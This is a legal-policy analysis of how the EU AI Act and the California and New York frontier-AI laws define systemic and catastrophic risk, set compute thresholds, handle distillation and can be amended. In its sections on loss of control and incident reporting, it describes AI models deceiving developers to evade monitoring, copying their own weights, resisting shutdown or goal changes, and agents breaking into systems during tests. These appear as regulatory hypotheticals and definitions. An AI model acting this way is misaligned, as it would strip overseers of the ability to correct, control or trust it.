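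An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the 2026 priorities for secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on a report by the news service MLex. The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold but that it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

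The Omnibus did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP and includes a duty to amend it when technological progress makes this necessary. Elsewhere the Commission has explained that it could change the value, add further thresholds, or both. The most specific advice is the JRC study's figure of 10^26, but the JRC published that as the opinion of outside experts, not as its own proposal. According to JRC (2025), the wider group of experts behind the study informed the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission knows their work well.

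### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and distillation

Even a well-chosen threshold would work only while training compute remained a good guide to capability. Caputo argues that frontier AI laws rest on a "pretraining paradigm", in which developers build better models mainly by using more data and compute in the first stage of training. He cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. The supply of text is also limited. One estimate puts the total at around 300 trillion tokens, while leading models were using about 15 trillion.

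On those figures, a developer could still use 20 times as much text, so a data shortage alone can't explain the disappointing runs. Caputo acknowledges that others dispute the slowdown. His legal argument depends only on the weaker claim, which is true, that developers have found other important ways to improve their models. His main example is "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

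Developers train such models partly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Caputo doubts that the EU threshold captures this source of capability unless regulators stretch the Act's wording "quite far". I don't think the wording needs much stretching to cover reinforcement learning done before release.

Under recital 111 of the EU AI Act, training compute includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's statute explicitly includes reinforcement learning.

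Counting compute is not enough, because a training stage that uses little compute can add a lot of ability. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base model and improved it with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, although they wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the same year that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If that is right, a ranking by compute puts the more advanced model below the older one, though this is only one pair of models and the figures are outside estimates.

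Computation at the time of use is a harder case. A reasoning model often gives better answers when it can spend more computation on a question, but Recital 111 covers only activities before deployment, so this computation is not counted. A customer with a large data centre might therefore get abilities from a model that its training compute did not indicate.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, can also keep a capable model under the threshold. Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens, then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, although Meta needed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the larger model.

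Recital 111 mentions the generation of synthetic data, but not the earlier training of the model that generates it. If the Commission counted that training too, nearly every small model trained on a large one's output would enter the upper tier, including many much weaker than the large model. The guidelines do treat smaller variants of a larger model as general-purpose if the larger one met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge, but that rule concerns general-purpose status, not systemic risk. A company that buys synthetic text through a competitor's online service also can't measure the compute that went into it.

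Erben and colleagues expect problems like these to recur, since any precise rule for counting compute gives developers a reason to design around it.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which models deserve regulatory oversight and further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, is quantifiable, and can be measured early and verified by outsiders. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the think tank CFG, similarly calls the compute threshold imperfect but the best method available. It also warns that the duties attached to the threshold could be outdated before they took effect.

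The hardest advantage of compute thresholds to replace is that they can apply before training starts. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer usually settles its configuration and commits its chips in the last two weeks before the main training run. At that point it can estimate the total compute with high confidence, and it typically has another two to six months of training ahead. No one can test the model's abilities then, because it doesn't exist yet. The regulator learns little about the model's risks from an early notification, but has time to find evaluators and prepare tests.

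Compute also tracks cost. A company that can pay for 10^25 FLOP can usually pay for a safety team, so the threshold keeps most of the burden away from universities and small firms. Erben and colleagues think the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because a developer can contest the classification of a harmless model and the Commission can designate a dangerous one that falls below the threshold.

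This defence is convincing for the first AGI, which would probably come from a well-known company with a very large training run. It is weaker for successors trained with less compute than the threshold. Their developers would have no duty to notify under the compute presumption, so the Commission would have to find the models itself. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has scarce resources and needs a way to decide where to look. The Commission gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority in 2026, which supports his view.

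### Capability tests and regulation of developers

Testing what models can do would match the wording of Article 3(64) more closely than counting operations. A study in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce models' scores on a diverse set of existing benchmarks to a few underlying measures. A regulator could then compare a new model with the most advanced ones on a common scale. The scale would register gains from reinforcement learning or distillation even if they took little compute.

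Once the best models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can't show which of them is ahead. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that models quickly reach the top of existing tests, that new tests keep replacing old ones, and that there are no standard methods. It therefore supports compute for now, with a capability-based approach as an option. Developers also have to train a model before they can test it, and a developer that wanted to avoid the upper tier would have little reason to bring out its model's best performance.

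Capability tests could still be useful below the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They propose this to catch developers that under-report, but it would also help the Commission find efficient models it might want to designate.

The other main alternative is to regulate the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggested triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties for its work as a whole, so the regulator would not need to decide when a modified model became a new one or whose compute to count after distillation. A spending test would also partly answer the complaint from the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) that the Act's one-dimensional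 compute thresholds depart from technology neutrality, because it works the same way whatever training method a company uses.

The revenue tests in California and New York are a partial move toward developer-based regulation, but they apply only to companies that have already trained a model above the compute threshold. A fully developer-based law would drop that condition. Caputo thinks EU regulators have probably relied on a similar approach without writing it down, since they can monitor a few leading companies and examine whatever those companies produce.

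A spending threshold works while only a few rich companies build the most capable models. If efficiency improves at roughly the rates above, a small firm could eventually build or distil a model with the abilities of an earlier AGI. That efficiency would put the firm below the spending threshold and its model below the compute threshold.

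## Whether the laws rest on near-term harms

Legislators in the EU, California and New York wrote their rules for the most capable models partly to address dangers that nobody had yet seen, including loss of control, and those rules do not rest mainly on near-term harms. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses mostly concern familiar problems such as discrimination in hiring. Both sets of rules are best suited to cases where something goes wrong, but AGI could do serious damage while working exactly as its developer intended.

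### What "near-term" can mean

A harm can be near-term because people have already observed it, because they expect it soon, or because present kinds of AI system could cause it. A harm often fits one of these senses but not another. If an AGI released in 2029 refused to shut down, the danger would be only a few years away, but it would come from a new kind of system. Recruitment software that marks down older applicants is a present kind of system, and it may still be marking them down in 2036.

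The European Union was responding to observed harm when it added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. But legislators regulated powerful models without waiting for a catastrophe.

### The EU definition of systemic risk

Developers of upper-tier models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so that term's definition in Article 3(65) determines which dangers they have to look for. Osborne Clarke reproduces the definition in its copy of the amended Act.

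Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Act sets no minimum for either, so an unlikely harm can count if it would be severe enough. If a developer multiplied the two, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths would weigh as much as an accident certain to kill 100 people. The Act doesn't require this method, and a developer could reasonably give the rare catastrophe more weight because a society would find it harder to recover from.

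The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This excludes problems that weak models cause just as often, such as giving the wrong opening hours for a museum. A developer might argue that a danger is no longer specific to those capabilities once ordinary models pose it too. A court would probably resist that argument, since the most advanced models would still have the dangerous capability.

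The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of either the models' reach or their negative effects. Legislators adopted the Act under the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which explains the commercial wording. This requirement probably excludes few risks, because almost any disaster large enough to concern the AI Office would affect trade.

For AGI, the most important words are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which describe the negative effects. They cover harm that has not yet happened as well as observed harm, with no time limit, so a developer that can foresee a danger for 2034 has to consider it now. The Act does not define the phrase on its own, but it does define "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from a system's interaction with other AI systems.

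A developer whose safety policy discusses loss of control could hardly call it unforeseeable, especially after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026. The definition still doesn't cover harms that nobody has imagined. No law could make a company assess those, but a law could require the company to keep looking for them.

The effects must fall on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The last item is so broad that it could include almost any large social change. Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that depend on the model. The clearest case is a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use.

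The article gives no examples, but recital 110 gives many, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. It also lists help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. Legislators put observed and hypothetical harms in the same paragraph. However, a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot create a duty by itself.

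### Four fixed risks and an open list

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Appendix 1 of the Code describes each risk. The weapons risk is that a model makes an attack much easier to carry out or much more damaging. Loss of control includes cases where people cannot modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks, such as those using software that finds and exploits weaknesses automatically. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

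None of these risks strictly requires AGI. A model far less capable than a person at most work could still help a criminal write malicious code. Loss of control depends most on future progress, because a system that can plan for weeks and act alone is harder to stop than a chatbot.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out the steps. The developer first lists risks that could stem from the model, using five broad types that match the interests in Article 3(65). It considers what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, decides which are systemic and writes scenarios for those.

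ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples of what the list might contain. The Code's appendix also includes public mental health, discrimination, economic security and concentration of power.

Suppose a developer finds that many users have become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. It would put the risk to mental health on its first list and consider how far that risk depended on the model's capabilities and reach. If it decided in good faith that the risk was not systemic, it would not have to develop scenarios or run evaluations for it. The developer could not exclude any of the four fixed risks in this way.

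The process covers future developments as well as past ones. Under the Code's preamble, which includes the precautionary principle, signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. Signatories that sort a risk into tiers of severity must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must examine how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts this among the Code's advances over companies' existing practice and gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example. A model's tendencies matter even more for loss of control. Two models might be equally able to deceive their developer, but the one that often does so is more dangerous.

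### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

SB 53 is more precise than the AI Act, but it covers much less. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as a weaker sequel that tries to turn those recommendations into law.

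The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
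- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Most of this concerns autonomous behaviour, so California's legislators were clearly thinking beyond the chatbots on sale in 2025. But because of this focus on autonomy, the second item would not cover a cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage if criminals directed the model step by step. The EU's Code would cover it, because its cyber risk category includes models that enable people to attack.

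Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles it. The version New York legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They later amended the Act to follow California's definition, including its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

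The requirement that the harm come from a single incident may matter more than either figure. Suppose thousands of copies of an AGI each stole $1 million from a different company over a year. The total could exceed $1 billion, but a regulator would have to argue that the thefts formed one incident.

The laws also differ in what developers must report. The EU defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes at least one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights.

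Under California's law, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as well as loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if either leads to death or bodily injury. They also include cases, even without injury, where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

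Applied to the same four events, the two definitions give different results:

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, and the patient dies | Yes | No |
| A model unlawfully rejects thousands of job applicants because of their ethnic origin | Yes | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and seriously injures one person | Yes | Yes |
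| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring but hurts nobody | Probably not | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

California's rule is therefore better suited than the EU's to the early signs of loss of control, but less suited to harm that people already suffer. The Code narrows the EU's gap somewhat by also requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights to another computer. New York's list of incidents is close to California's, but its deadline is 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

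### Familiar harms in the high-risk rules

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Officials and companies were making decisions about people in these areas, sometimes unfairly, long before general-purpose AI. The European Union's Omnibus gives the example of a biased risk-scoring tool for public permits, which can in effect keep certain groups from using public services. These rules address near-term harms in the sense that existing kinds of AI system can cause them.

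When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Discrimination in hiring was a familiar harm, but legislators knew about it mostly from decisions made by people and older software, and they expected AI to repeat it.

AGI would not make these rules obsolete either, because an applicant refused a job over her ethnic origin suffers the same wrong whether a manager, a simple scoring program or an AGI made the decision. But the high-risk rules are hard to apply to AGI because they depend on a system's intended purpose.

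### The objection that frontier rules are speculative

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, compares the AI Act's idea of systemic risk with the older one in finance. In finance, it is the danger that one failure spreads through connected institutions, and the 2008 crisis is a well-documented case. The AI version also includes effects on society outside the technology, such as the erosion of democratic processes. Carey calls the risks of general-purpose models speculative and diffuse, and argues that legislators used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty about AI. He still wants the models regulated, but he finds the Act's thresholds empty because they don't define the risk.

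He uses a case from EU fisheries to show the danger of turning early science into law. Regulators set the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this, because catching the large fish left a stock less likely to produce large fish. The drafters of the Code may have made a similar mistake when they fixed four risks in 2025. If they did, the open list reduces the damage, because developers must also look for risks beyond those four.

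Carey is right that nobody could calculate the probability of loss of control the way a bank estimates mortgage defaults. But "speculative" does not describe the whole category. Article 3(65) includes actual harm, and developers can test now whether a model helps with a cyberattack. He also overstates his complaint about emptiness, because recital 110 and the Code describe the risks in some detail, though the compute threshold does not.

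He adds that the Act lets developers help define the risks, and expects them to favour those they can measure. As evidence, he cites a draft of the Code that moved fundamental rights from the risks developers must select to those they might consider. But measurability doesn't explain this change well. Statisticians have long had standard methods for detecting discrimination. Loss of control and manipulation are much harder to measure, yet both are among the four fixed risks. The drafters more likely prioritised harms that could become catastrophic.

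The final Code requires every signatory to build its list of risks from five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. A developer can still conclude that a particular threat to those rights is not systemic. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four fixed risks in July 2026, when it described the duties it was about to enforce. That suggests the AI Office will take such threats seriously, although a public statement cannot add a fifth fixed risk to the Code.

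The complaint that present harms come second is better supported by the timetable. The AI Office can already enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules. Until those rules apply, an applicant rejected by a biased program has to rely on discrimination and data protection law. The frontier statutes in California and New York leave discrimination entirely to other laws.

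### The objection that the Act avoids alignment and control

Khutsishvili makes nearly the opposite complaint. She argues that the Act's definition of risk comes from a legal and actuarial tradition in which people can foresee harms and assign them probabilities, and that AI models are too unpredictable for this. She also thinks that the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety but stops short of alignment, control and corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

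She is mistaken about the wording of the Act. She supports her argument with the sentence in recital 110 on the factors that influence systemic risk, but the next sentence refers to control and alignment. The Code covers corrigibility without using the word, because its definition of loss of control includes a model that people cannot modify or shut down.

A narrower version of her criticism still holds. No article in the Act requires a developer to make its model aligned or corrigible. The developer must assess and reduce the risk, and under the Code it proposes and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The decision to release a model can therefore depend on how likely the developer thinks a serious loss of control is. Two competent teams might put the chance at 1% and at 0.01%, and a company could in good faith release the model on the lower figure but not on the higher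 one. The AI Office can challenge the estimate but may not have a better one.

Legislators had a good reason to stop there, because no accepted test shows that a highly capable AI system is aligned. A car regulator, by contrast, can require brakes and measure the stopping distance. If the Act had required proof of alignment, the AI Office would have had to accept weak evidence or keep every advanced model off the market. Some people would favour keeping AGI off the market, but legislators would need to choose that openly rather than bring it about by requiring proof that nobody can provide.

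### Harms that need no accident

Suppose an AGI could do the work of most accountants, translators and software testers at a tenth of the cost. The resulting unemployment could fall within Article 3(65), because it would stem from the model's high-impact capabilities and affect both the market and society as a whole. The mention of "economic security" in the Code's appendix supports this reading. SB 53 would not cover the unemployment, because people who lose their jobs suffer neither physical injury nor property damage, and no single incident causes the loss.

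The EU's broader wording might make little practical difference. A developer evaluating its model would count the ability to do accounts as a success. Developers can block instructions for making a weapon and leave the rest of the product intact, but blocking accounting would remove what customers had paid for. A developer could sell less, but its competitors might take the business. Each developer could also argue, with some justification, that its own model caused only a small part of the unemployment.

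The Code includes concentration of power among its examples of risks, so a signatory has to consider it. But the company that develops the first AGI might also be the one that gains the most power. It would then have a conflict of interest in judging whether its own success endangers society. The same conflict doesn't arise with biological weapons, because no AI company wants its customers to build them.

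Governments could also use AGI to gain power, but the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act. If a government's security services used AGI to watch its opponents, their system would be outside the Act, though the model's developer might still have duties if it also sold the model commercially.

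The law protects least against a slow loss of human influence. For example, a ministry might let an AGI draft its letters, then its budgets and finally its policies. The drafts would be good, and officials would approve them. Ten years later, the staff who knew how to write a budget would have retired. The ministry would stop functioning if officials switched the system off, but because they could still do so, this would not clearly be loss of control under the Code.

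There would never be an incident or malfunction to report. Tests of the model would not reveal the problem either, because the dependence would be in the ministry. Khutsishvili argues more broadly, and persuasively, that treating systemic risk as a technical property of models leads regulators to overlook the institutions that determine whether harm occurs.

### The limits of product safety law

The AI Act is built on the New Legislative Framework, which, as Carey explains, the EU has traditionally used to regulate product safety. Manufacturers check a product before selling it, and authorities can order them to correct or withdraw it if it is dangerous. This approach suits harms that people can trace to a product and that the manufacturer can reduce without destroying the product's value. It suits a model that explains how to make a nerve agent reasonably well, because the developer can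 train the model to refuse.

Mass unemployment doesn't fit the EU AI Act's product-safety approach, because the harm would come from a product that worked. Governments have other tools for it, such as unemployment insurance, taxes and retraining, most of which the EU's member states control. Article 2 of the Act also allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. If a company has grown too powerful, competition law is a more natural response than a model evaluation. A ministry that wants to avoid depending on an AGI can keep enough trained staff to work without it.

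There is still a case for using the AI Act to give warning of automation. A developer learns what its model can do before anyone else, perhaps months before release. Under the Code, signatories already gather forecasts of technical trends and estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk. The AI Office could also ask them to estimate which occupations their next models could largely automate. These estimates would fit the Code's reference to economic security and cost little compared with the tests developers already run.

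Carey's criticism would be more accurate if the AI Office went further and treated every large social change as a systemic risk. Developers would have to write about everything from wages to family life, and the Office's limited staff would have to read it. That would leave less time to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a danger the developer can actually reduce.

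## Changing the rules without passing a new law

Without a new law, the European Commission can change which models face the AI Act's strictest duties, but not the duties themselves. If an AGI were trained with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission could lower the threshold by delegated act, probably within about a year, so that those duties applied. Parliament and the Council would have to legislate if a safeguard were needed that the Act doesn't contain, such as a licence before training.

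Delegated acts are one of several instruments for keeping the Act up to date. The faster ones mostly carry less legal force.

### Reviews every four years

The review clause is the slowest instrument. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to report on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, so only two of these reviews, in 2029 and 2033, fall due before 2036. Some narrower reports are due earlier, including one by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

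There is also an annual check, but it covers only the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. No yearly duty applies to general-purpose models. The AI Office must develop a method for assessing risk levels to guide the reviews, but that method also covers only uses and practices.

The Commission carries out the reviews itself and nobody can block them, but a review doesn't change any rule. If the Commission finds a problem in the model chapter's duties, it can propose an amendment, which takes effect only if Parliament and the Council pass it. Article 112 also requires the Commission to propose amendments whenever developments in technology make them necessary, so it doesn't have to wait until 2029.

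The annual check can lead to faster changes in the high-risk list. The Commission can add a new use by delegated act if it falls within an area already on the list, such as employment. Adding a new area requires legislation, as does any change to the prohibited practices, which is why the EU needed the Omnibus to ban "nudification" apps.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standard can specify how to meet a duty, for example how to test a model, but it cannot add or remove duties.

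Several parties can stop or delay a standard. The standards bodies can refuse the request, their committees can fail to agree, and the Commission can decline to publish the reference. A member state or the European Parliament can also file a formal objection.

The Act sets no fixed period for producing standards. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and they were still delayed when the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, more than three years later. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" through an implementing act.

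Standards could eventually replace the Code of Practice, since Article 53 lets developers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. Companies would gain legal certainty, but the AI Office might find it harder to keep testing methods current. For example, a method for detecting deception in today's models could be out of date before a committee finished revising it.

### What delegated acts can change

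Delegated acts are the Commission's strongest instrument short of proposing a new law, because they can change the text of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 97* lists every provision that allows them. Four of these provisions concern general-purpose models, and together they cover the first five rows of this table.

| Part of the rules | Can a delegated act change it? |
|---|---|
| The 10^25 FLOP threshold | Yes |
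| Benchmarks and indicators of high-impact capabilities | Yes, by adding to them |
| Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model | Yes |
| Annexes XI and XII, the contents of a model's documentation | Yes |
| Methods for measuring compute and energy use in that documentation | Yes |
| The definition of a general-purpose model | No |
| The exclusion for models still in development | No |
| The definition of systemic risk | No |
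| The duties to document models, reduce risks, secure models and report incidents | No |
| The prohibited practices | No |

If AI systems began to do most of the work of building their successors, the Commission could probably use its power over documentation to amend Annex XI and make developers describe how much of a model's development they had automated. This would give the AI Office better information about automated research. But the Commission could not use a delegated act to make developers limit that research, because that would be a new duty.

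Parliament and the Council could not remove this limit by adding more provisions to Article 97. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, allows them to delegate to the Commission only the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The essential elements have to stay in the law itself. Parliament and the Council must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power they delegate.

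The Treaty does not list what is essential. The Court of Justice applied the same principle in 2012, when it annulled rules that let border guards patrolling the EU's sea borders stop, board and search ships. The Council had adopted the rules as an implementing measure, but the Court held that giving officials such powers over people involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. By the same reasoning, requiring a licence to train an AGI would almost certainly be essential, because it would let officials forbid a company's main activity.

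A change to a number can be harder to classify. Legislators clearly had in mind changes like raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission raised it to 10^30, however, no existing model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A court might well find that the Commission had in effect abolished the main route into the upper tier, even though it had only changed a number.

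### Amending the compute threshold

Suppose the Commission decides in January 2027 to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't need a request from Parliament or the member states, because Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

The AI Office prepares a draft, and the Commission must consult experts named by each member state. The Commission normally also publishes such drafts for four weeks of public comment. The Act sets no time limit for this stage.

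If the Commission adopts the act on 1 July 2027, it must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, until 1 October, and either can extend the period by another three months, to 1 January 2028. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority of national governments. An objection from either stops the act, but neither can amend it, so a Parliament that preferred 3 × 10^25 would have to reject the whole act and ask the Commission for a new one.

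If neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects, the new threshold takes effect in October 2027, or in January 2028 if the objection period is extended. It could take effect earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

The AI Act has no urgency procedure, so only early approval can shorten the wait. Some other EU laws have one. The 2021 law on COVID-19 certificates, for example, let the Commission adopt a delegated act that applied immediately in urgent cases, but the Commission had to repeal it if Parliament or the Council objected. The AI Act's objection period is also longer than some others. The machinery law, which the Omnibus also amended, allows two months, with a possible extension of two more.

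Drafting often takes longer than the objection period. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission published a draft delegated act on researchers' access to data in October 2024 and adopted the act in July 2025. It took effect at the end of October 2025, about a year after the draft was published.

Changing the rules without a new law can also take far longer. The EU's 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and Sweden sued. The EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law, but the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017. A government suing over the AI threshold would have a weaker case, because Article 51 sets no deadline and the words "when necessary" give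 the Commission a lot of discretion.

The Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers over models yet. Its official copy of the Act as of 27 July 2026 marks the changes made since 2024, all of which come from the Omnibus. The Commission holds the power over the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, although delegated acts already in force would remain valid.

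In an emergency, the European Commission could designate a single dangerous model instead of changing the threshold, and Parliament and the Council would have no period in which to object. But each designation covers only one model. If 30 small companies each distilled a version of the same AGI, the Commission would have to assess 30 models and justify 30 decisions, while one delegated act lowering the threshold might cover them all.

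### Revising the Code of Practice

The AI Office can start a revision of the Code of Practice whenever it considers one appropriate. Independent experts led the drafting of the first version, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. They began at the end of September 2024 and published the final text in July 2025, a little over two months after the deadline in the Act. A revision limited to one chapter might be quicker, because the drafters would have a text to start from.

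A revision of the Code could change much of what developers do in practice, for example by adding a fifth fixed risk or requiring better tests for loss of control. But it cannot extend the duties in Articles 53 and 55 to new companies or create duties that have no basis in those articles.

No institution has a formal veto over the drafting, but a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025. A stricter revision might lose other signatories. Those companies would then need to show the AI Office that they comply with the Act in some other way. The drafters therefore have a reason to avoid demands that the largest developers would reject.

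The Commission can also refuse to accept a revised Code. Under the procedure introduced by the Omnibus, the Commission alone assesses whether a code covers the duties, although it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Developers can rely on a code only if this assessment is positive. For the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission explains that signing a code has less value as evidence of compliance if the Commission has not assessed it.

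The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union" (earlier text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). Legislators removed the power because they considered approval unnecessary for a document with limited legal effect. The Commission never used it for the 2025 Code, so nobody knows how far general validity would have affected companies that had not signed.

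The Commission still has one binding alternative, an implementing act under Article 56. Through such an act, it can set common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, in particular if it finds that a code is inadequate. These rules would apply to every developer. A committee of national officials would vote on the draft and could block it by a qualified majority. Parliament would have no veto, which could make this route faster than a delegated act. But the Commission would probably first have to declare that the Code it approved in August 2025 is inadequate.

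### Guidelines and alerts from scientists

Guidelines are faster still, because the Commission writes them itself and can revise them at any time, and neither Parliament nor the Council can block them. The Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models in April 2025 and published them in July.

The Commission could use new guidelines to drop the language requirement that counts against ESM3, or to change how it counts the compute behind synthetic data. But if it read the Act more broadly than the text allows, a developer could challenge the resulting decision in the Court of Justice, and a judgment against the Commission might leave the law narrower than before.

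An alert from the Scientific Panel can be the fastest instrument because it doesn't require changing any rules. The Commission selects the panel's members, who are independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier, and it must give its reasons. The AI Office can then demand information from the developer, test the model or start the designation process.

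The Act sets no minimum period for any of this, so the AI Office could in principle respond within days. It could also do nothing, since under Article 90 it "may" use its powers but doesn't have to. The panel itself cannot restrict a model. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so outsiders may not know whether the panel has sent one.

Alerts could help most with efficient models that stay below the threshold. Scientists often notice within days of a release that a small model performs unusually well, and if its weights are public, they can test it without the developer's help. They would have less evidence if a company kept its model private.

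### California and the limits on US agencies

SB 53 gives no agency a power like the Commission's to change the compute threshold. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether legislators should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These reviews are more frequent than the EU's general ones and focus on the most advanced models, but the department can't change the definitions itself. It also has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes slower harms.

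If the department recommended a lower threshold in January 2027, legislators could pass a bill by September, and if the governor signed it, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. The EU's process might take about as long. But California can move faster in an emergency, because an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, takes effect as soon as the governor signs it.

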